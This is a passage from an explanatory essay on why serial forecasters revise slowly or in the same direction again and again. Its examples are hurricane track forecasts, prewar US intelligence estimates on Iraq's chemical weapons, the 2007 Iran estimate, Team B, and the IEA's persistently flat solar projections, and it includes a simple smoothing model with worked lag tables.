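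Laboratory evidence shows that people reward consistency and that others learn to be consistent in response. In another experiment from their 2011 paper, Falk and Zimmermann asked people to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, after telling them that the number was the same in both. In one treatment, a second group of participants then chose between two estimators for a third task, and their pay depended on how well the chosen person did. They could see only the gap between each person's two estimates. An estimator whose answers differed by five or less was chosen about 70 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for one whose answers differed by more than 31.

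The estimators had expected this. Their two answers differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 in a control group whose members were not up for selection. In the control group, people whose answers were similar also tended to be more accurate. Among people competing for selection, that relationship almost disappeared, because the poor estimators had made their answers similar too. In the published version of the experiment, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), Falk and Zimmermann conclude that consistency does go with skill, and that people act consistently because others value it. Readers who judge a forecast series by its steadiness may likewise be encouraging its makers to keep it steady.

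*Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (Li, 2003) models an adviser who gives an early report and then a later one based on better information. If able advisers learn faster than average ones, a change of mind can also suggest ability, because an adviser needs confidence in the new information to admit the early mistake. Average advisers still repeat their first report too often, because they know their own changes of mind are more likely to be in the wrong direction, and their reputation depends on accuracy as well as consistency.

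In Li's model, asking an adviser for one more report can make the earlier ones less honest, because an average adviser may stick to an old position for now if they expect another chance to correct it. A forecast series offers such a chance after every edition except the last.

Falk and Zimmermann ran experiments with a fixed right answer. They expect consistency to lose its value when everyone knows that circumstances have changed, and someone who repeats an old view then looks rigid. They suggest that this is why politicians work so hard to explain what has changed before they announce a new position. A forecaster on a fast-moving subject can point to changed circumstances in almost every edition.

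### Workload

A full update takes time because forecasters may have to rerun a model, check that dozens of figures agree and rewrite the accompanying explanation. It is quicker to change only the figures that the latest data have clearly made outdated and leave the rest until there is time for a proper review.

Bürgi and Ortiz (2022), in *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing*, found signs of this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey asks for quarterly and annual figures, which must be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2 percent in every quarter, and so an annual average of 2 percent. The first quarter comes in at 3. If the forecaster keeps the annual figure at 2 percent, the other three quarters must now average about 1.67 percent, so the forecaster has responded to good news by cutting the forecast for the rest of the year. At the next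 full review, the forecaster raises the later quarters again.

Bürgi and Ortiz found that, after allowing for the quarters in between, forecasters in the survey had a small tendency to lower their forecast for three quarters ahead when they raised the one for the current quarter. When the statistical office revised past growth upwards, forecasters raised their current-quarter forecast and lowered the one for three quarters ahead.

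These offsetting changes may explain part of the puzzle about individual and average forecasts. A forecaster who cuts the figure for a quarter and later restores it makes two opposite revisions, so someone who is slow to rethink the year can look like someone who overreacts to each quarter. In Bürgi and Ortiz's data, regressing each growth revision on the previous one gives a slope between −0.17 and −0.36 for individuals, depending on the horizon. For the consensus, the slope is between 0.36 and 0.38 at the two shortest horizons and close to zero at the third. They estimate that reluctance to change the annual figure accounts for 40 to 80 percent of the apparent overreaction, depending on the measure.

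Forecasters' reluctance to revise may come from lack of time, a wish to protect the annual story, or both. Either would produce the same pattern in the forecasts, so the pattern can't show how much each contributes. If a total stays the same while some of its parts rise, other parts have to fall, and readers may mistake those falls for news. This can happen with any publisher that updates the details more often than the headline.

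### How users react when forecasts change

Weather forecasters revise far more often than economists, and they know within days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a new forecast of each storm's track every six hours, so a storm that lasts a week goes through 28 editions. *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction* (Zelinsky and Pasch, 2023), a training course by two of the centre's staff, teaches that the previous official forecast is a strong constraint on the next one, and that forecasters should normally change it in small steps. Zelinsky and Pasch describe the centre's philosophy as "better to lag events a little bit", because people may stop believing the centre if it shifts a track a long way and then has to shift it back, which forecasters call "windshield wipering".

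Forecasts of Hurricane Dennis in July 2005 show how staying close to the last edition can help. At 12:00 UTC on 6 July, the official track reached the coast in the far west of Florida, close to the average of the computer models. Six hours later the models had swung sharply west towards New Orleans, but the forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. By the following morning most of the models had swung back east, leaving the official forecast in the middle of the range and very close to the path Dennis took.

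Hurricane Irene, in August 2011, was a harder test for the centre because the models drifted in one direction for several days. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011) reproduces the forecasters' notes in a lesson headed "Don't Make Any Sudden Moves!" As the models moved east, away from Florida, the forecasters moved their own track east in steps. Their track was still west of the models' average late on 21 August, and slightly west the next morning after two more moves. It did not lie very close to the average until 23 August. The next day the models jumped further out to sea, then came back within twelve hours, closer to the official track. Staying close to their previous forecasts left the forecasters a little behind while the models drifted, but kept them from following a false turn once the drift had stopped.

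Trainers choose storms that make their point, but the overall record gives them some support. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) reports that the centre's forecasts are at least as good as the best computer models in accuracy and in consistency from one run to the next. The centre's forecasters seem to make up elsewhere for any accuracy they lose by favouring continuity.

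The claim that changes damage trust has been tested much less. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency On User Trust*, Burgeno notes that meteorologists believe it and so can be reluctant to change a forecast when newer and possibly better information arrives. *The Impact of Inconsistent Forecasts on Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2018) tested this belief with a decision about closing schools. Participants saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday for Wednesday's snowfall, decided whether to close, rated their trust, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They lost points if they stayed open and six inches or more fell. In the first experiment, with 363 people, the two forecasts differed by 1.5 inches on average when they disagreed, and half of the changes crossed the six-inch threshold.

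Changing forecasts lowered trust, but in most cases wrong forecasts lowered it more, so a forecaster who holds back a good revision to protect trust will probably lose more of it than they save. It is also uncertain whether changes lower trust or raise it. In a later experiment on school closures, people trusted forecasts more when they had changed, perhaps because the change alerted them to the uncertainty.

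The participants soon learned how much snow had fallen and could judge the snow forecaster by that. Readers of a forecast for 2060 have only the revisions to judge by, so they may give them more weight.

### The case for smoothing

Staying close to the last figure can improve accuracy when the new information is mostly noise. Suppose each run of a computer model misses a storm's eventual position by a random amount, typically 100 miles. A forecaster who always publishes the latest run will miss by about 100 miles and shift the forecast by about 140 miles between editions. A forecaster who gives the last published position a weight of 0.6 and the new run a weight of 0.4 will, after a while, miss by about 50 miles and shift the forecast by about 45 miles. The gain is smaller in practice, because model runs six hours apart share many of their errors.

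When each run is noisy, the best estimate is a blend of old and new, so a forecaster who publishes that blend is not smoothing in the strict sense. Much of what the hurricane centre does may be this kind of blending. Strict smoothing makes the published figure less accurate than it could be, so it needs a different defence.

The defence of staying close to the last forecast is that revisions cause problems for readers. A hurricane warning goes out 36 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are expected, and if the forecast track swings away and back, officials may prepare the wrong stretch of coast. A ministry that has based its budget on a forecast must redo its calculations when the forecast changes. A publisher who wants to limit these problems will accept some error in return for smaller revisions.

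To put that trade into an equation, let m be the forecaster's belief, p_prev the figure in the last edition and p the figure to publish now. The forecaster chooses p to minimise

(p − m)² + c(p − p_prev)².

The first term is the cost of departing from the belief. The second is the cost of departing from the last edition, and c says how heavily the second weighs against the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives

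(p − m) + c(p − p_prev) = 0,

and therefore

p = [c/(1+c)]·p_prev + [1/(1+c)]·m.

This is the smoothing equation, with λ = c/(1+c). If c is zero, the forecaster publishes the belief. If c is 1, the published figure lies halfway between the belief and the last edition. If c is 1.5, λ is 0.6, so the last edition gets 60% of the weight.

The weight c equals λ/(1−λ), which is also the slope estimated in the error test. The average slope of about 0.7 that Coibion and Gorodnichenko found would mean forecasters mind a revision about seven-tenths as much as an error of the same size. That figure is probably too high, because part of the slope comes from averaging.

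The squared terms penalize one change of ten points ten times as heavily as ten changes of one point. This assumes that readers can absorb small adjustments but not large ones. A planner who has to redo the same work after any change, however small, would prefer a single ten-point change.

### The cost when the subject keeps moving

After a single piece of news, smoothing delays the full response and the lag then dies away. If the forecaster's belief keeps moving in the same direction, the lag never closes. Suppose the belief moves by g in every edition, and write L for the lag. Just before a new edition, the published figure is behind by the old lag plus the new movement, L + g. The edition closes a share 1 − λ of that gap and leaves the rest, so the new lag is λ(L + g). The lag stops growing when

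L = λ(L + g), which gives L = [λ/(1−λ)]·g = c·g.

Take a forecaster with c = 1.5 who expected an event in 2045 and whose belief then moves two years earlier in each edition.

| Edition | Belief | Published year | Revision (years) | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2045 | 2045 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2043 | 2044.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2041 | 2042.9 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2039 | 2041.4 | −1.6 | 2.4 |
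| 4 | 2037 | 2039.6 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2035 | 2037.8 | −1.8 | 2.8 |
| Much later | falls by 2 each time | falls by 2 each time | −2 | 3 |

The same preference for continuity produces a longer lag when the subject changes faster. With c fixed at 1.5, the series falls a year and a half behind a belief that moves one year per edition, and six years behind a belief that moves four. Because the lag depends on movement per edition, it also depends on the time between editions.

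Once the lag has settled, smoothing no longer spares the reader any revisions. The published date moves by two years in every edition, just as it would if the forecaster published the belief, but it is also three years out of date. By the forecaster's own measure, the penalty per edition is c·g² for publishing the belief and c·g² plus (c·g)² for smoothing, which with these numbers is 6 against 15. Smoothing helped only in the first few editions, when the published date was still moving more slowly than the belief.

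The forecaster lags because they treat each edition as if it were the last. If they expected the trend to continue and gave later editions as much weight as the present one, holding back now would only add to the next revision. The extra penalty for moving further in this edition would equal the penalty avoided in the next, so the forecast would settle with no lag. Smoothing therefore suits changes that may reverse, as those in the Dennis guidance did.

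Good revisions are unpredictable, so a forecast that keeps moving in one direction is a sign that something is wrong. If revisions are independent and rises and falls are equally likely, five in a row will all go the same way only one time in sixteen. Some runs have innocent explanations. The median date for an event moves later as time passes without it happening, and a projection that leaves out policies nobody has adopted can shift the same way repeatedly as new ones are adopted. Otherwise, the model that turns evidence into forecasts is probably at fault.

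Suppose a quantity doubles between editions, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, and a forecaster predicts the fifth value by extending a straight line through the latest two. The forecast is 5 after the second value, 8 after the third and 12 after the fourth. The forecaster publishes an honest belief each time and responds at once to every new figure, but the forecasts still rise in every edition and are always too low because the straight line leaves out the acceleration.

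Smoothing adds to an error of this kind. Suppose the forecaster in the table, whose published date has settled three years behind the believed one, has good reason to expect three more moves of two years each. The believed date should then be six years earlier, which makes the published date nine years too late. Giving up smoothing would remove three of those years, but the other six would remain until the forecaster changed the model.

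## Intelligence estimates: how earlier judgements carry over

Intelligence agencies publish most of their forecasts in words, and analysts writing a new edition carry over assumptions as well as figures from the last one. An agency's published position on a question is its analytic line. The best-documented example of a line that lasted too long is the US view of Iraq's chemical weapons before the 2003 war, because two official inquiries later read the classified papers and questioned the analysts. The agencies had assumed since 1991 that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons, and they read new evidence as if that were certain. They were not smoothing their estimates, since their figure for Iraq's stockpile jumped in 2002.

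### How the line enters an estimate

The terms of reference for a National Intelligence Estimate set out the questions that the drafters must answer, and those questions can take an earlier answer for granted. In September 2002, with Congress about to debate war, Senator Bob Graham asked for an estimate on the status of Iraq's programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The National Intelligence Council called the result *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. An analyst who thought that the programmes had ended would have had to dispute the question before answering it. The officers who gathered reports from human sources had the same problem. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), found no guidance that told them to find out whether Iraq had the weapons. They had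 to find out how much Iraq was producing and where it kept its hidden stocks.

The council's officers then oversee the drafting. The council's vice chairman told the committee that an estimate typically takes three to six months. For the Iraq estimate, the officers had their orders by 12 September, circulated a draft on the 23rd, met the agencies' analysts for one day on the 25th and got the agency heads' approval on 1 October. To save time, they started with language from existing papers.

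Haste only partly explains why estimates repeat earlier judgements. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), all four of them former senior intelligence officers, reviewed the prewar intelligence on Iraq for the Director of Central Intelligence. In *Collection and Analysis on Iraq*, they found that preparing any estimate consists mainly of compiling judgements from earlier products and debating the points of disagreement. The analysts who wrote those products usually draft the estimate too, so readers may mistake it for a second opinion.

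When the agencies' specialists meet to settle the text, adding a dissenting footnote is a lot of trouble for a small doubt. The 2002 drafters wrote that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried unsuccessfully to have the word deleted, then decided the point was too minor for a footnote. A CIA analyst later told the committee that the CIA's specialists did not think "primarily" was right either.

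Outside experts usually review the agreed draft. The timetable for the Iraq estimate was too short for this, and the vice chairman doubted that a review would have helped, because any experts the council called in would have been "an amen chorus".

Busy readers are most likely to see the key judgements, a short summary at the front. In 2002 they included the flat statement that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. The main text contained no such sentence about chemical weapons, and in December 2000 the agencies had still written "we believe". John McLaughlin, the deputy director of central intelligence, admitted in remarks carried by PBS that publishing the summary without sufficient caveats had been a significant error. *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the public version went further and turned hedged judgements into blunt assertions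 of fact.

Kerr and colleagues describe the overall effect as the "conversion of heavily qualified judgments into accepted fact". Analysts had to add more and more caveats because they had so little direct evidence, but nobody took this as a reason to review the basic assumption. The Senate committee describes a related fault it calls layering, in which analysts built new assessments on older ones without carrying the older uncertainties forward.

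### The Iraqi chemical stockpile

| Date | Publication | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | DIA assessment | 10 to 100 tonnes of agent and precursors |
| 1999 | Joint estimate | 10 to 100 tonnes of agent, and perhaps enough precursors for 200 more |
| December 2000 | Joint assessment | 100 tonnes of agent or less |
| December 2001 | Estimate on foreign missiles | Up to 100 tonnes |
| October 2002 | Estimate on Iraq's weapons | Probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly as much as 500 |
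| January 2003 | Separate estimate | 100 to 500 tonnes |

The DIA's 1997 range covered both finished agent, such as mustard or sarin, and precursors, the chemicals used to make it. The 1999 range had the same numbers but covered agent alone.

The 1999 range rested on gaps in Iraq's accounting, as nobody had observed a stockpile of any size. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors compared what Iraq had made with what it could prove it had used or destroyed. More than 1,500 tonnes of precursors and about 550 shells filled with mustard agent were unaccounted for. In 1998 the inspectors found Iraqi air force documents which indicated that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran in the 1980s than they had thought, and so might have more left. Such gaps could mean hidden weapons, but they could also mean bad records or undocumented destruction.

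The upper limit of the 1999 estimate, 100 tonnes, became the lower limit in 2002, according to *Case Study*, the 2005 chapter on Iraq by a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. New production alone cannot justify that change. If Iraq had between 10 and 100 tonnes and then made more, its minimum would be 10 tonnes plus the smallest plausible output. In a footnote, the 2002 drafters justified the lower limit by citing Iraq's precursors, production capacity, motives and military needs. They based the upper limit of 500 tonnes on Iraq's 1991 stocks and its limited means of delivery.

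The new evidence in 2002 was a set of satellite pictures of tanker trucks parked at suspect sites. Iraq had used trucks of that type with chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They inferred from the scale of the movements that Iraq had already issued the weapons to its forces, and from this that it had restarted production within the past year. Suppose an analyst was 80 percent sure of each inference, given the one before. The probability that all three were right would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The drafters listed Iraq's possession of chemical weapons among the judgements in which they had high confidence.

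The activity in the pictures was also less new than it looked. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of Iraq's suspected weapons programmes in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again around Baghdad and at suspect sites in March 2002, the month analysts began to see more trucks. If a truck visits a depot one day in five, ten pictures will show it about twice and thirty pictures about six times, although nothing at the depot has changed. The Al Musayyib barracks, one of the most important sites, had not been covered regularly before, so analysts had no earlier level of activity to compare with. The commission found that many of them did not know about the change in coverage. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and logistics.

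Analysts also reinterpreted evidence that did not fit. One source reported that Iraq had built a castor oil plant that could help make sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin. They took the report to mean that the plant could make both, rather than discounting the source.

A chemical weapons analyst at the State Department thought that his colleagues had calculated the 500-tonne upper limit "very poorly", but did not dissent. He told the Senate committee that the lower figure of 100 tonnes was reasonable and longstanding, and that "up to" 500 was plausible. He was using the age of the 100-tonne figure to support it, even though it had previously been the maximum and was now the minimum.

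In November 2002 the council sent readers of the estimate a supplementary memorandum admitting that it had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of the stockpile. Two months later the agencies repeated the range of 100 to 500 tonnes in another estimate. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in the meantime and found no evidence of active weapons programmes. Many analysts gave this little weight because they believed Iraq was good at hiding things.

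Analysts who assume that Iraq conceals its weapons successfully can follow the rules of probability and still learn almost nothing from a failed search. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and inspectors make ten independent searches and find nothing. If each search had an even chance of exposing any weapons, the analysts' confidence should fall below 1 percent. If each search had only a one-in-twenty chance because Iraq hides weapons well, their confidence should fall only to 84 percent.

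The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpile, only some munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, so the correct figure in every row of the table was close to zero.

Nordhaus's regression would not have detected the problem. From 1999 to January 2003, the revisions to the upper figure were 0, 0, +400 and 0 tonnes. Regressing each revision on the previous one gives a slope of −0.5, which an economist might interpret as overreaction.

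### Political pressure or an old assumption

The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers. It lists five signs of that influence. The Vice President repeatedly visited CIA headquarters, officials demanded access to raw intelligence, the drafters worked unusually fast, an unusual number of agencies dissented, and political appointees at the Pentagon set up their own intelligence operation.

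Both official inquiries found no evidence that pressure had shaped the judgements. The Congressional Research Service quotes James Clapper, who ran the agency that analysed satellite imagery in 2002, telling senators in 2010 that the cause was "ineptitude". This testimony deserves limited weight because analysts have little reason to admit that they gave in, and pressure can work without anyone noticing an order. Kerr and colleagues leave open whether the climate contributed.

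The pattern of the judgements is better evidence that analysts were not bending to political demands. Policymakers pressed the agencies at least as hard for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but analysts kept to their view that the two had no operational relationship. Some agencies rejected the majority's claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, and the Air Force dissented about Iraqi drones, but no agency dissented from the chemical section. In October 2002 the agencies also wrote that Iraq's attempt to buy US mapping software strongly suggested an interest in attacking the United States with drones. They retreated from this in January 2003, and by early March, just before the invasion, the CIA was calling it an open question. Analysts yielding to political pressure would probably not have given up such a useful claim at that point.

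The agencies' assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons also predates the pressure on them. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had concealed a much larger programme than they had thought possible. They corrected their mistake by assuming that Iraq was hiding weapons, but held on to that assumption for too long.

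Intelligence agencies were already repeating old judgements about Iraq in the 1990s. They thought it would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon once it had a dedicated programme. In October 1997, six years after the Gulf War, they reaffirmed the same estimate, noting that they did not know whether the starting point was in the past or the future. Five to seven years meant 1996 to 1998 if counted from 1991, but 2002 to 2004 if counted from 1997, so readers who saw the same words in successive papers could not tell whether the forecast had moved.

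Neither pressure nor inertia alone therefore explains the chemical estimate. Pressure does not explain why analysts already believed in a hidden stockpile, and inertia would have left the figure at 100 tonnes or less. The figure changed because analysts interpreted ambiguous pictures in a way that only the old assumption could support. Pressure more plausibly explains the short deadline and the confident tone. Strong official interest may also have made analysts less likely to question an assumption their readers shared, although Kerr and colleagues doubt that a review would have changed such firmly held views.

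### Iran: an open reversal

In December 2007, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the key judgements of an estimate that overturned US intelligence agencies' previous position on Iran. In 2005, the agencies had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

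The drafters ended the published text with a table that set the 2005 judgements beside the new ones, making the change easy to see. Donald Kerr, the deputy to the Director of National Intelligence, who was not involved in the Kerr review of Iraq, explained that the text was published because officials had made many public statements that relied on the 2005 assessment and the agencies' understanding had since changed.

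The forecast dates for Iran barely moved. In 2005 the agencies thought Iran was unlikely to make a nuclear weapon before the early to mid-2010s. In 2007 most of them thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. A reader who followed only the dates would have missed the reversal. In the Iraqi case, the figure changed but the assumption stayed the same.

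Critics objected mainly to the emphasis. The drafters had defined a weapons programme as warhead design and any secret uranium work, which left out the enrichment Iran carried out openly. Dennis Ross, a veteran Middle East diplomat, argued that producing the nuclear material is the hard part, and that the estimate had "created a new story line" although nothing had changed. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that Iran might be putting off work on the warhead until the material was ready. According to the Congressional Research Service, many people also thought it unwise to publish the judgements during a diplomatic campaign against Iranian enrichment.

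The critics had a point about the opening sentence, which emphasized the work Iran had stopped. The central finding has held up better. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that only some activities continued afterward.

The agencies revised some of the 2007 conclusions in a new estimate in early 2011, but published neither the estimate nor its key judgements. The public could therefore compare the 2007 judgements with those of 2005 but not with those of 2011. The reception of the 2007 edition may have made the agencies more cautious about publishing.

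### Team B

In 1976 critics of the Soviet estimates tried to break with the agencies' established judgements by having a different group write a rival version. The agencies had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s, and the critics argued that they were still doing so. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Outside panels, known together as Team B, received the same secret evidence as the agencies' own analysts. This went further than the validity studies of 1955 to 1962, in which the estimators had checked their own earlier work.

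Three panels examined missile accuracy, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. The name Team B now usually refers to the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Pipes's panel argued that the estimators had counted weapons carefully but assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win such a war.

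The panel had no established position to defend, but its organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Its conclusions were therefore predictable.

Some of the panel's forecasts were badly wrong. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the navy might have done so without the United States noticing. Analysts of Iraq later reasoned in the same way, taking missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

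In 1989 the CIA reviewed the agencies' estimates of Soviet strategic forces from 1974 to 1986 and found that the estimates had consistently overstated the pace of modernisation. Team B had therefore pushed for higher figures when the existing ones were already too high. The critics were right that the estimates had been too low in the 1960s, but the agencies had since begun to err in the other direction.

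A rival team can still help expose assumptions that the regular analysts no longer notice. The assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans was worth challenging, and a similar challenge on Iraq might have shown how much the analysts' judgement depended on assuming concealment. The Senate committee found that the agencies had formal methods for this, including "red teams" and devil's advocates, but did not use them to test that assumption.

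### Directive 203

After the Iraq failure, the newly created ODNI set common standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. It issued the directive in 2007 and replaced it with the present version in 2015. Analysts must explain, avoiding boilerplate, how a major judgement relates to earlier published work and how new information or different reasoning led to it. They must also point out significant differences between agencies.

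Under this rule, the October 2002 estimate would have had to explain why 100 tonnes had changed from a maximum to a minimum. The rule would have been a weaker check on the January 2003 estimate, which could truthfully have said that its range matched October's. Other parts of the directive address this weakness by requiring analysts to state any assumption on which an argument depends, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgement. In January 2003, an honest statement of assumptions would have said that the whole range depended on Iraq having hidden or rebuilt its weapons.

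The exemption for recurrent products keeps daily crisis reports short, but it means readers cannot tell whether analysts have re-examined an unchanged judgement or merely left it in place. The Iraq experience suggests that readers may assume it has been re-examined. The commission's *Case Study* criticises the President's Daily Brief because a "daily drumbeat" of articles on one topic seemed to add confirmation, even when every article relied on the same source.

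ODNI has amended the 2015 text at least twice. A 2022 amendment strengthened the independence of the ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints about bias, and a later, undated one requires agency heads to train analysts in the standards every year. Neither changes the rules on consistency. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203, under a notice that the office is reviewing its policies for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, records amendments to two other directives in early 2025 and none to Directive 203, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the 2022 amendment. The rules on consistency therefore appear unchanged, though the review could still alter them.

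The directive also forbids analysts to shape their judgements to suit a policy, and a recent case tested that rule. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States, which contradicted the administration's case for using wartime deportation powers. According to Just Security, the chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS". Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts are learning to keep quiet because of firings and the withdrawal of security clearances. If so, requiring them to explain every change could discourage them from making changes.

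The council is also understaffed. The CIA has been reluctant to lend it analysts, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026), and the council has always depended heavily on them for research and drafting. With fewer people to do new work, its drafters are likely to rely more on existing papers, as the Iraq team did when it was short of time.

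## Annual technology outlooks: the case of solar power

For most of two decades, the International Energy Agency raised its solar figures while keeping the assumption behind them, much as the US agencies did with Iraq's chemical stockpile. Each autumn it raised the starting point of the solar projections in its World Energy Outlook to match the latest installations, but again projected that yearly installations would stop growing almost at once. Solar panels are quick to build and fairly easy to count, so anyone can compare an edition with the outcome within a few years.

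### How an agency rebuilds an outlook

Each year the IEA updates its outlook with the latest energy data, technology and market trends, and government policies, according to the abstract of *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). Staff feed these into a large simulation model of energy markets, which the agency had developed over more than 20 years by 2019, and run it once for each scenario. They keep the model's structure and most of its assumptions from year to year, which saves work and keeps editions comparable.

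New data automatically correct a forecast's starting point, but the assumptions that determine what happens afterwards, such as a limit on how much solar power a grid can absorb, stay the same until someone decides to change them.

Capacity is the total power of all the panels in place, and additions are the panels that people install in one year. If additions stay flat, capacity still rises, but in a straight line. Suppose additions are really growing by 30 percent a year, and in every edition the modellers hold them at the latest known level:

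| Edition | Additions in the latest year of data (GW) | Projected additions in year 5 (GW) | Revision (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Year 2 | 130 | 130 | +30 |
| Year 3 | 169 | 169 | +39 |
| Year 4 | 220 | 220 | +51 |
| Outcome | – | 286 | – |

If a(s) is the latest known figure for additions when edition s appears, and k is the yearly growth rate, the projection for every later year is a(s). In the next year's edition the projection is (1+k)·a(s), so the revision is k·a(s), and the revision after that is (1+k) times as large. Nordhaus's regression of each revision on the last would therefore give a slope of 1+k, or 1.3 at 30% growth. Smoothing alone can't produce a slope above 1, because the forecaster gives the last edition a weight of less than 1.

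Like the forecaster who extended a straight line through a doubling quantity, these modellers revise fully and without lag. Their whole error comes from projecting a flat line.

### Thirty years of editions

For several years, the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted the International Energy Agency's successive solar projections on one chart with the actual additions. The line for actual additions curves upwards, while each projection branches off it and runs roughly level. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* says that the agency raises the starting point every year but never seems to adjust the trend after the first year.

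Errors in projected additions accumulate in projected total capacity. In its 2015 outlook, the IEA projected 1,405 GW of solar capacity in 2050 under the policy settings of the time. Evans and Viisainen (2024) point out in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the world had 1,610 GW by 2023. The 2024 edition projected more than 16,000 GW for 2050, about 30 percent more than the previous year's edition and more than eleven times the 2015 figure. The agency also raised its projections for battery storage. Its 2022 edition projected 1,296 GW for 2050, while its 2024 edition projected 1,630 GW for 2030.

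Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland did the broadest check. Their peer-reviewed paper, which they summarise in pv magazine, covers every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022, including both the business-as-usual scenarios and those designed to meet a sustainability target. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of wind power, and especially solar power, were far too low.

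These two findings are compatible. Total demand depends on populations, incomes, buildings and vehicles, which change slowly, so extending recent trends predicts it well. Solar power also supplied so little energy for most of the period that even a huge error in its forecast hardly affected the total. A reader who judged the outlook by its headline demand figures would have found a good record.

The three researchers favour an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, and their own figure for solar capacity in 2050 is about four times the agency's most ambitious one. Their check of past editions does not depend on that figure. They also found that even in the agency's 2022 net-zero scenario, annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040; the world added 605 GW in 2025.

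### The 2018 edition against the outcome

In the 2018 edition's main scenario, the New Policies Scenario, solar additions stay at around 100 GW a year for two decades. The world had roughly 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018.

| Period | Projected additions per year (GW) | Actual additions per year (GW) | Actual as a multiple of projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 100 | 135 | 1.4 |
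| 2019–2023, average | about 100 | about 220 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | about 100 | 540 | 5.4 |
| 2025 | about 100 | 605 | 6 |

The 2020 figure comes from the agency itself, as reported in PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The last two rows use pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), which puts growth in 2025 at 12 percent. Counts vary a little between sources (Lopez and colleagues give 593 GW for 2024), but the gap is far too large for the counting method to matter.

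By the end of 2025 the world had about 2,750 GW of solar capacity. The projection assumed constant additions of 100 GW a year, which gave 1,200 GW by that date and would not have reached 2,750 GW until about 2041. It was only moderately wrong after two years, so a reader who checked it in 2020 might have put the gap down to bad luck. But actual annual additions grew by about 35 percent a year from 2020 to 2025.

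### Why the projected additions stayed flat

Koomey compared scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 editions to see what made solar power grow in the agency's model. Governments let their support schemes expire in the Current Policies Scenario and renew them in the New Policies Scenario. Renewal nearly doubled yearly solar additions by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition. A third scenario, with stronger policies, roughly doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the modellers treated policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one.

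A flat projection of annual solar additions leaves out the falling cost of panels. Each time cumulative production has doubled, the cost per unit has fallen by 20 to 25 percent. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years to a starting total of 500 GW brings it to 2,500 GW, or about 2.3 doublings, which should cut the cost by 40 to 49 percent. The flat projection therefore implies that buyers who take 100 GW a year at today's price would take no more at a little over half that price.

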